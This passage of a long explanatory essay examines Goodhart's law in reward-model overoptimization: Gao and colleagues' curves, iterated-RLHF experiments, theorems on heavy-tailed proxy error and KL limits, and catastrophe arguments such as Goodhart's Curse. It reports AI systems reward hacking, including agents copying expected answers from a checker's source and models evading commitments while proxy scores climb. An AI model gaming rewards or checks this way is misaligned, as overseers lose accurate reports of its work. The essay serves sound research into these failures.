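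The regressional reading has weak support. It needs a well-defined slope for the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues report that they found no satisfactory fit for the proxy scores, linear or otherwise. They also rescaled each proxy afterwards to match the gold model's preferences as closely as possible. Under the bell-curve assumption, this rescaling approximates a Bayes estimate, so it should have removed most of the regressional shortfall. Any remaining gap probably had another cause.

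Their case for the extremal reading is mainly by elimination. The simple noise model rules out a downturn, but one occurred, so they infer another cause. They acknowledge that the cause could also be noise with a different distribution. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, selection alone can make the goal fall, without any move into unfamiliar territory. β shrinks as proxies grow, which fits the idea that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers, but larger models presumably make smaller errors of every kind.

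Gao and colleagues' account of the causal effect differs from the one in the paper they cite. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant list this situation, an "ignored shared cause", among the effects that are not causal. The example also fails for best-of-n, because if informativeness makes answers long, the longest of 100 existing answers will usually be among the more informative. Reinforcement learning could produce the problem by teaching a model to pad, and that would be causal in the 2017 sense. But Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate the extremal effect, and they had seen optimized models write very long answers in other experiments. Their curves can't be used to tell whether such padding is causal or extremal.

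Their adversarial variant is narrower than the one they cite, because the 2018 definition requires an agent with its own goals but does not require that agent to be powerful. If a language model counts as an agent, training it on the proxy's score resembles the 2018 model of a cobra effect, in which an incentive adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's goal.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

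If the downturn comes from unfamiliar answers, retraining the reward model on the new answers should reduce it. Assuming that α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds of this retraining would raise the final gold score by βd log k and leave whatever α captures unaffected.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the test with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, each restarting training from the original language model, it stayed positive even at that divergence. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but using only the newest labels, in the same amount each round, also helped a great deal. That last result is the best support so far for the extremal reading, because the difference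 was in which answers the reward model had seen. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small overshoot never went away.

The result fits Gao and colleagues' formula less well. The formula describes a model that keeps moving further from its starting point, and in Wolf and colleagues' study, the runs that continued from the previous round's model did worst. One such setup never recovered from overshooting in its second round. These runs are not a strict test of the formula, because it assumes many short rounds and each of theirs was long enough to overshoot.

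The benefits of retraining a proxy may also fade quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 training steps in every round, even though each update had realigned it. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to overoptimization.

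The role of data is clearer now too. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove that, if gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

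where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first part of the minimum accounts for the early rise in proportion to √KL, which Gao and colleagues had found by fitting. The second part means that data run out as a source of improvement, and very slowly: √(log M) grows by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold scores in their experiments followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the experiments confirm the slowness better than the exact formula. They did not use human labels or actual reinforcement learning.

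Aouad and colleagues' proof also bears on the argument about Bayes. To show that a gain close to the limit is achievable, they use the expected gold score given all the comparisons, a Bayes estimate, as the proxy. With that proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score, so more optimization pressure can stop raising the gold score but can't lower it. In their model, a fall in the gold score therefore means that the reward model is worse than the best estimate the data allow.

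A downturn is not universal either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold score did not support 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain from reinforcement learning against several proxies, but it levelled off rather than collapsing. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model training on legal questions learned to avoid committing to an answer. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, while its proxy score climbed. The paper reports a qualitative match with Gao and colleagues, but its three checkpoints show only the fall, not the initial rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had identified four possible courses for the true reward: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overrates every answer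 by the same amount is a simple case of steady improvement, because it still ranks the answers correctly and selecting by it does no damage.

### The four names in 2026

Recent papers on AI systems still use the four names but seldom keep all the definitions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a study of AI agents that cheat on programming tasks, keeps the 2017 meaning of the causal variant and redefines the other three. It defines the regressional variant as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure, which could describe any of the four. For the extremal variant, it requires the goal to get worse past some threshold, although Manheim and Garrabrant required only that the old relation fail. Its adversarial variant covers any optimizer that exploits the gap between proxy and goal, such as an agent that reads the checking program's source code and copies out the expected answers.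 The agents in the study were told to cheat, but they clearly have the ability that Gao and colleagues thought models lacked in 2022.

| | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Selecting on the proxy also selects its error | High proxy values lie where the old relation fails | The regulator's own action breaks the relation | An agent with other goals breaks it |
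| Demski and Garrabrant | The correlation is imperfect | As in 2018 | Raising the proxy fails to raise the goal | Agents manipulate the proxy, including ones that the search itself turns up |
| Gao and colleagues | The proxy depends on noisy features | Answers leave the range of the training data | Selecting a correlated feature fails to raise the goal | The trained model manipulates the proxy |
| *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* | The correlation weakens under pressure | The goal gets worse past a threshold | Raising the proxy does not move the shared cause | The optimizer exploits the gap |

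*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes regressional Goodhart as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum". In the 2018 model the correlation does not break there, as the bell-curve example showed. The label is still defensible because of what the paper studies, which is assistants that promise to read files one by one and then process them in a batch. Human raters could not reliably detect this from the text alone, so the reward misses part of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant count that, under selection, as a worsened regressional effect or an extremal one.

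*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four names correctly but adds that they separate "benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap". The 2018 paper makes no such distinction. Garrabrant called only the regressional effect benign, and an extremal effect can be severe without anyone seeking it. In the same passage, the 2026 paper concludes that the gap is a property of the proxy and not of the optimizer's intent. This is hard to reconcile with the adversarial variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant define by an agent's differing goals.

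### Which wording the AI papers quote

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the slogan as Goodhart's law and describes it as "originally from economics", without naming Strathern. Gao and colleagues also open with the slogan, and later credit the law's "modern formulation" to Hoskin and the underlying ideas to Campbell and Goodhart. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, gives both the 1975 remark and the slogan. It too credits the slogan to Hoskin, whose sentence was different. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Goodhart together with Manheim and Garrabrant for the slogan, but Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper quotes only the 1975 remark. Demski and Garrabrant also quote the remark, but they use the law to mean that optimization amplifies small differences between what people ask for and what they want.

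The slogan is an odd introduction to these experiments because, read literally, it implies that a reward model stops being a good measure once someone optimizes against it. According to OpenAI's post, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, so optimizing the reward model still helped up to that point. The post's advice not to optimize a proxy "too much" describes the curves better. Gao and colleagues write that too much optimization "can hinder ground truth performance, in accordance with Goodhart's law". That is a claim about the goal, which neither the slogan nor the 1975 remark mentions.

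## The claim that optimizing a proxy makes the goal worse

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein named the strong version of Goodhart's law in the essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022). Under this version, if people effectively optimize a measure that has become a target, whatever they wanted it to track "will grow worse". By this Sohl-Dickstein means "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". If that is right, a school that pushes exam marks hard enough will teach its pupils less than a school that ignores marks.

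### Training error and test error

The claim generalizes from overfitting in machine learning. The builder of a prediction model wants it to be right about new cases but can train it only on cases already collected. The error on the training cases is the proxy, and the error on a separate set of test cases stands for the goal. Both errors fall early in training. Later, the training error keeps falling while the test error levels off and then rises, because the model has begun to fit chance patterns in the training data.

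A small example has the same shape. Suppose an analyst has ten data points and one input that really helps to predict the outcome. The input accounts for a variance of 4 in the outcome, and chance adds a variance of 1. The analyst then adds irrelevant inputs to the formula, and each one gives it more freedom to match the ten points. If all the inputs follow independent bell curves, ordinary regression gives these average squared errors:

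| Inputs in the formula | Error on the ten training points | Error on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The useful one | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The useful one and three irrelevant ones | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| The useful one and seven irrelevant ones | 0.2 | 9.0 |

With eight inputs the formula fits the training points best and predicts new cases worse than a formula with no inputs at all.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this pattern extremely general in machine learning, but the essay also describes when it does not hold. In its small experiment, models with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters learn the same ten data points. The smallest cannot match the points exactly and draws a smooth curve near them. The largest matches them all and is still smooth in between. Only the middle one, which has just enough parameters to match every point, behaves wildly everywhere else. Sohl-Dickstein therefore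 lists making the model much bigger among the remedies and says it works surprisingly well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a similar point in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Modern neural networks usually do best when they are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and the test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called "double descent". So more effective optimization does not always make the goal worse, even in the field the claim comes from.

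Sohl-Dickstein calls the essay's examples from outside machine learning "possibly facile". One is that cash bonuses for publications lead to paper mills. The examples are plausible, but none includes a measurement of the goal before and after the proxy was optimized.

### The sentence under Strathern's name

The strong version is now also credited to Strathern, which makes an analogy from 2022 look like a finding from 1997. One web note, *Goodhart's Law Corrupts Every Metric*, quotes Sohl-Dickstein's sentence word for word but credits it to Strathern's 1997 paper. It also says the strong version draws on the idea of overfitting in machine learning, which would be odd for a paper on university audits. The mistake may have started with Sohl-Dickstein's essay, where a footnote correctly credits Strathern with the slogan.

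### Three kinds of error

Building a model in which the strong version holds is surprisingly hard. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for one where optimizing almost the right thing "produces worse results than not optimizing at all". Using the goal plus random error as the proxy does not usually produce this result, because more optimization still helps on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same simple setup, in which the proxy M is the goal G plus an error ξ. They keep only the top share α of cases by proxy score and ask what happens to the goal as α shrinks towards zero. In all but one of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal, so a case's goal value gives no information about its error. With independent error, the answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

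A worked example shows why. Suppose a funder has a large pile of proposals, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. A reviewer's score is the worth plus an independent error, and the funder accepts every proposal that scores at least m. A worthless proposal needs an error of at least m to get in, whereas a good one needs only m − 1. The share of good proposals among those accepted is therefore

P(ξ ≥ m − 1) / [P(ξ ≥ m − 1) + P(ξ ≥ m)]

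If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a cutoff of 3 accepts a good proposal with probability 0.0228 and a worthless one with probability 0.00135, so 94% of the accepted proposals are good. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1), the probabilities at the same cutoff are 1/8 and 1/27 respectively, and 77% of the accepted proposals are good. An exponential distribution, in which the error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, lies on the border between light and heavy tails.

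| Cutoff | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The effect of a stricter cutoff depends on how many times likelier a good proposal is to clear it than a worthless one. Under the bell curve this ratio is 7 at a cutoff of 2 and 110 at a cutoff of 5, and it keeps growing. Under the exponential it is always 2.7, so the funder gains nothing by raising the cutoff. Under the power law it falls from 8 towards 1 as the cutoff rises, because a score of 100 almost certainly reflects an error so large that the proposal would have got in whatever it was worth.

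El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same three patterns as selection on the proxy gets stricter. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal among the selected cases levels off. With the same goal and power-law error, it rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average of the whole population. When goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases tends to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. If goal and error both have power-law tails, the heavier tail determines the outcome, and when the goal's is heavier, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1.

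Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions, again for independent error. They first assume that the error is "subexponential", a slightly stricter form of heavy-tailed, and that the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Roughly, "subexponential" means that when two such errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost always huge by itself. Then the goal's average value among cases scoring above t returns to the population average as t grows. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

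For log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations showed the average goal rising, falling and rising again to a better value than before, but they could not prove whether this was real. The first theorem also applies here, because log-normal errors are subexponential. It implies that even if the second rise is real, the average must come back down to where it started once the cutoff is strict enough.

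### What harm requires

The power-law column never drops below 50%, and no error that is independent of the goal could push it lower. Any error large enough to carry a worthless proposal over the cutoff would also carry a good one over, so good proposals are always at least as likely to get in. The same argument covers any spread of goal values and any rule that gives higher scores at least as much weight as lower ones. With independent error, optimization can waste effort and lose gains it had made, but it can't leave the goal worse on average than picking at random. The strong version must also assume that errors depend on the goal and tend to favour bad cases.

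This can happen without heavy tails. Suppose the reviewer's errors follow a bell curve and average zero for both kinds of proposal, but are twice as spread out for worthless ones, perhaps because those are vaguer. If the funder accepts every proposal scoring above a cutoff, the share of good proposals among those accepted is 62% at a cutoff of 1, which is better than chance, but falls to 50% at 2, 25% at 3 and about 0.5% at 5. Score and worth still have a positive correlation of 0.30 across the whole pile.

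El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem covers a more extreme case, in which goal values range from zero down without limit. The proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere, but the error's tail gets slightly heavier as the goal gets worse. As selection tightens, the average goal value falls without limit, because the highest proxy scores come from where the error's tail is heaviest, which is among the worst cases.

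Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among cases scoring above a high threshold m, the average goal is close to

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If we assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), the expected goal rises without limit as the proxy increases, whatever the correlation between goal and error. Without that assumption, the expected goal can fall. With variances a = 1 and b = 4 and covariance c = −1.5, it drops by a quarter of a point for each extra point of proxy. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so nobody who had checked would use it. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, no proxy looks good at first and does harm later.

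In the second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be larger where the goal is smaller. Among outcomes with an error above x, the average goal is (η/x)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b gives the errors a lighter tail. With η = 1, outcomes with errors above 10 have an average goal of 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.001 if b = 4. So a lighter tail makes the average goal fall faster as x grows, whereas with independent error, heavier tails are the harmful ones.

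Kwa and colleagues also warn that light tails do not guarantee a good result when the error depends on the goal. In their example, the goal follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They say the average goal approaches 0 as the proxy threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because the cases in that band with goals near 1 need the smallest error to pass. Either way, the average goal stops improving, although the proxy is right on average at every level of the goal.

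In practice, dependence could come from the optimizer's own effect on the world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, using a proxy that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn variants of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The variant that did best on the goal scored 56,539 on it, while the variant that did best on the proxy scored only 986 on the goal. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. The proxy's best variant scored far below the best option, but the strong version of Goodhart's law would require it to score worse than a variant picked at random.

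### Several meanings of "strong"

El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" for versions of Goodhart's law. Informally, further optimization of the proxy is useless under the weak law and harmful under the strong one. They define the terms formally by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top cases, which is near zero under the weak law and negative under the strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead define them by the value the goal eventually reaches, and add a "benign" case.

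| What happens under ever stronger selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Worse than doing nothing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy and goal stay correlated, and the goal reaches its maximum | No Goodhart effect | No Goodhart effect | No |
| The correlation fades, but the goal keeps rising | Weak | Benign | No |
| The goal levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak | No |
| The goal rises, then falls back to the population average | Strong | Weak | No |
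| The goal falls to its lowest possible value | Strong | Strong | Yes |

The fourth row is the power-law case, whose label changes from strong to weak between two papers that share an author. Kwa and colleagues call the same outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Only the last row matches what Sohl-Dickstein meant.

The second row shows a weakness in the 2024 paper's formal test. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation fades to zero, which the test counts as weak, yet more selection is still useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* has the same problem, since it says that optimization becomes useless when the correlation falls to zero from above. It also cites Majka and El-Mhamdi for the term "benign" but applies it to goals with heavier tails than the error, which belong in the first row.

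Other sources express the strong claim in the slogan's words. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that makes the true reward worse, then explains it by saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The slogan would be equally true of every row of the table except the first.

### Training with a limit on change

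The results so far are about selection. Companies that train chatbots against a reward model usually also penalize KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward model stays accurate near its training data. Kwa and colleagues examined this assumption mathematically. They defined a heavy tail as one that thins out more slowly than any exponential.

They prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some retrained model gets an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original stays arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by producing extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often. For example, if an answer's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Retraining the model so that 1% of answers score that high, while keeping the relative frequencies within each group the same, raises the average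 reward by about 15. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten answers. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With bell-curve rewards of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the goal has a light tail, its average stays about the same as the original model's, even though the reward is much higher. This outcome is no worse than the starting point, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it.

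The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, and the goal might grow with them. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the average reward is large, a model can raise it further by making rare cheating answers more extreme, and stay under the cap by letting the quality of its other answers fall. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the goal without limit.

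Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily. In the example above, the common order-2 form is 11.5 nats for the first change and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty grows as the cheating gets rarer. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the gain in reward for a family of heavy tails that doesn't include power laws. The cap applies to the proxy and doesn't guarantee that the goal improves.

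### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

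Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for texts that Starling would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The theorem describes the opposite case, a large gain in reward for a small divergence. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

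Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test their method, they had to create heavy tails by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Gold scores then no longer rose steadily with proxy scores under KL control, and the relation was smoother under Rényi control. The transformation keeps the order of the scores, so picking the best of n answers gives the same result before and after it. The tail of a proxy is therefore limited evidence by itself. A heavy tail matters when training maximizes the average score, but the result of selection depends only on which cases rank highest and how good those are.

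A light-tailed reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues think it strongly suggests one, because a heavy-tailed goal would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error, which they consider unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how this could happen. If a proxy never gives extreme scores but some outcomes are disastrous, the error on those outcomes, M − G, is huge because G is so low. A star rating that stops at five would behave like this if one five-star product in a million were deadly. Data on reward scores can't show whether the error is heavy-tailed, because the error also depends on the goal.

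The declines in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured also suggest that the error depends on the goal, because light-tailed, independent error would keep the goal rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier tails. Heavy tails alone don't as easily explain the runs in which Wolf and colleagues saw the gold score drop below its starting value. Independent error never takes the average below the start if training only shifts weight towards higher-scoring answers, though real training doesn't meet that condition exactly.

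Optimizing a proxy can also leave the goal roughly unchanged. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the true reward averaged 0.03 and the proxy 1.02. The paper presents this as Goodhart's law. Judged by the true reward, the optimization was useless, but judged by accuracy on a small test set, which dropped early in the run, it was harmful. Whether a result supports the claim that optimizing a proxy makes the goal worse can therefore depend on how researchers choose to measure the goal.

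### The five questions

The strong version claims that optimizing a proxy makes the goal itself worse. Unlike the earlier versions, it cannot be confirmed or refuted by a falling correlation between the proxy and the goal. In the bell-curve case, the correlation weakens while the goal improves.

Optimizing a proxy can make the goal worse even when nobody games the proxy. In the overfitting example, the analyst's extra inputs cause the harm, so keeping the criteria secret would not help. Stopping early would help, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it the most effective tool machine learning has against severe overfitting. It works because the analyst can watch the error on data held back from training. A school or ministry that wanted to stop early would need a similar check, such as the no-stakes test that England gives to a sample of pupils.

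How much optimization it takes to make the goal worse depends greatly on the tail of the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99. If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the error follows a bell curve, their formula has the correlation starting to fail at roughly the top one in 50 billion. Even with power laws, the rule of thumb doesn't always hold. When the goal also had a power-law tail, trouble began only at about one case in four million, although the rule would have suggested one in 256. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody knows the tail of the error. That is fair for a goal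 nobody can observe. But if people can measure the goal occasionally, at some expense, they can at least notice when it starts getting worse.

Sohl-Dickstein writes without qualification that the goal "will" grow worse, but the theorems support only a conditional claim. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the strong outcome "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI, arguing that the gap between what developers specify and what they want can grow in many directions that the proxy ignores. This argument shows at most that the error may be heavy-tailed, and if the error is independent of the goal, a heavy tail only returns the goal to its starting level. Showing harm also requires separate evidence that the errors are largest where outcomes are worst, which may well be true of a proxy that leaves out something people care about.

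The goal can therefore end up anywhere from its maximum to its minimum. It can also be falling while still far above where it started. In the table of proposals, with power-law error, the share of accepted proposals that are good falls from 89% at a cutoff of 2 to 66% at a cutoff of 5. A funder who saw that fall would be right to loosen the cutoff but not to give up on reviews, since without them only half the accepted proposals would be good.

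## The argument from imperfect proxies to catastrophe

People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe often cite Goodhart's law. A short version of their argument appears in the *Goodhart's law* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. According to the entry, it would be dangerous for a powerful AI to optimize even a generally good proxy for what people care about, because the proxy will break down "in accordance with Goodhart's law". The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

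1. A powerful AI will optimize a proxy for what people value.
2. The proxy differs from what people value.
3. The AI will put extreme optimization pressure on the proxy.
4. By Goodhart's law, the link between the proxy and what people value collapses under such pressure.
5. Therefore the AI will destroy what people value.

MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024).

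The second premise has good support. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which leave gaps because covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive, and argues that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible" for similar reasons. The first premise is more open to dispute, since it treats an AI as something that maximizes one fixed quantity. Someone who grants the first three premises still needs to know which version of the law the fourth uses.

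### Goodhart's Curse and the optimizer's curse

The most careful statement of the argument is *Goodhart's Curse*, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The article combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006.

Suppose someone has to choose among three options that are each worth 0. The estimate of each option is its true worth plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the person picks the highest one, which averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 1,000 such options, the average disappointment is 3.24. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper replaced some simulated figures but kept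 the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

This is the regressional effect again, and it does no harm in the example because every option was worth 0. Yudkowsky gives another example in which it does. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, so the chosen action is worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for an action picked at random. Choosing by the estimates does harm here because the worst actions have the noisiest estimates, which is the kind of dependence between error and goal that the strong version requires.

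Goodhart's Curse applies this to an AI that maximizes a proxy U, which its designers hoped would match their true values V. An AI that searches for high values of U will tend to find places where U is higher than V. This can happen without any ill will on the AI's part, and a more capable AI searches a larger space and finds larger errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayes estimate, which uses prior knowledge to correct the original estimate. For example, anyone who knew about the $100 errors would largely ignore those five estimates. Yudkowsky replies that a wide enough search will also find any flaws in that prior knowledge.

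In the article, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". He credits Garrabrant with observing that the curse does no harm when proxy and goal jointly follow a bell curve and are positively correlated. He also describes an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness and fills the world with microscopic smiley faces. An AI that made people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but nowhere near the maximum. The best outcome for the goal therefore scores fairly high on the proxy, but the best outcome for the proxy is worthless. Yudkowsky offers this asymmetry as a hint about the missing condition.

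### What each version of the law would prove

| Version used in premise 4 | What follows about the goal |
| --- | --- |
| 1975 remark | Unpredictability: past data on the proxy and the goal tend to stop being a guide |
| Slogan | Unpredictability: the proxy no longer shows how the goal is doing |
| Regressional | A shortfall: the goal is lower than the proxy suggests, but may be far higher than before |
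| Extremal | Unpredictability: the old relation fails, and the new one may be better or worse |
| Causal, 2017 definition | No gain: the goal does not respond |
| Causal, 2018 definition | Unpredictability: the goal may rise, fall or stay where it was |
| Adversarial | Whatever suits the other agent |
| Heavy-tailed error, independent of a light-tailed goal | No lasting gain: the goal returns to the population average |
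| Strong version | Harm: the goal ends up worse than if nobody had optimized |

Only the strong version leads directly to harm. The adversarial variant could too, if the AI is the adversary, but that requires an extra premise about the AI's goals. Harm also need not be catastrophic, since a goal can end up only slightly worse than before. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the loss will be large, which Goodhart's law does not provide.

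### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, try to give that reason. In their model, people value several attributes of the world. For a website that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The AI's proxy covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

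If the optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main condition is, roughly, that for any chosen level of value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns and rising costs can produce this. If an attribute the proxy omits can also fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, however well the AI's designers picked the attributes to include.

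A small example from Neth shows how much depends on the lowest level. The value of the world is x + y, where x is its happiness and y is its beauty. Resources allow only combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The AI maximizes only happiness.

| Starting point (x, y) | Lowest possible beauty | Value at the start | Value at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
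| (3, 3) | −100 | 6 | −95.7 |

The same proxy can do moderate harm, a little good or enormous harm. Neth objects that the second theorem shows only what would happen if the lowest levels were low enough, and that it does not apply to any measure of value with a worst possible level.

Neth replaces its condition with a more modest one called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given the first theorem, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is easy to believe if the proxy omits clean air, and much harder to believe if it omits the colour of road signs. The condition does not determine how quickly things get worse, and Neth acknowledges that the result holds only in the long run.

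### Proxies that are slightly wrong

A proxy can also include everything people value and still get some of it wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose that cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each. A robot rewarded for the attic and the bedroom has an unhackable proxy, because the proxy never gives a higher score to a worse set of rooms. A robot rewarded only for the attic will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms.

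Their main theorem covers AIs that can follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including policies that act at random. For these AIs, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards never varies. For example, suppose the best policy earns 1 and the worst earns 0 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a middling policy earns 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. Both rewards rank these three policies in the same order. But a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the best and the worst earns 0.5 on both, so it ranks above the middling policy on the proxy but below it on the true reward. If the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

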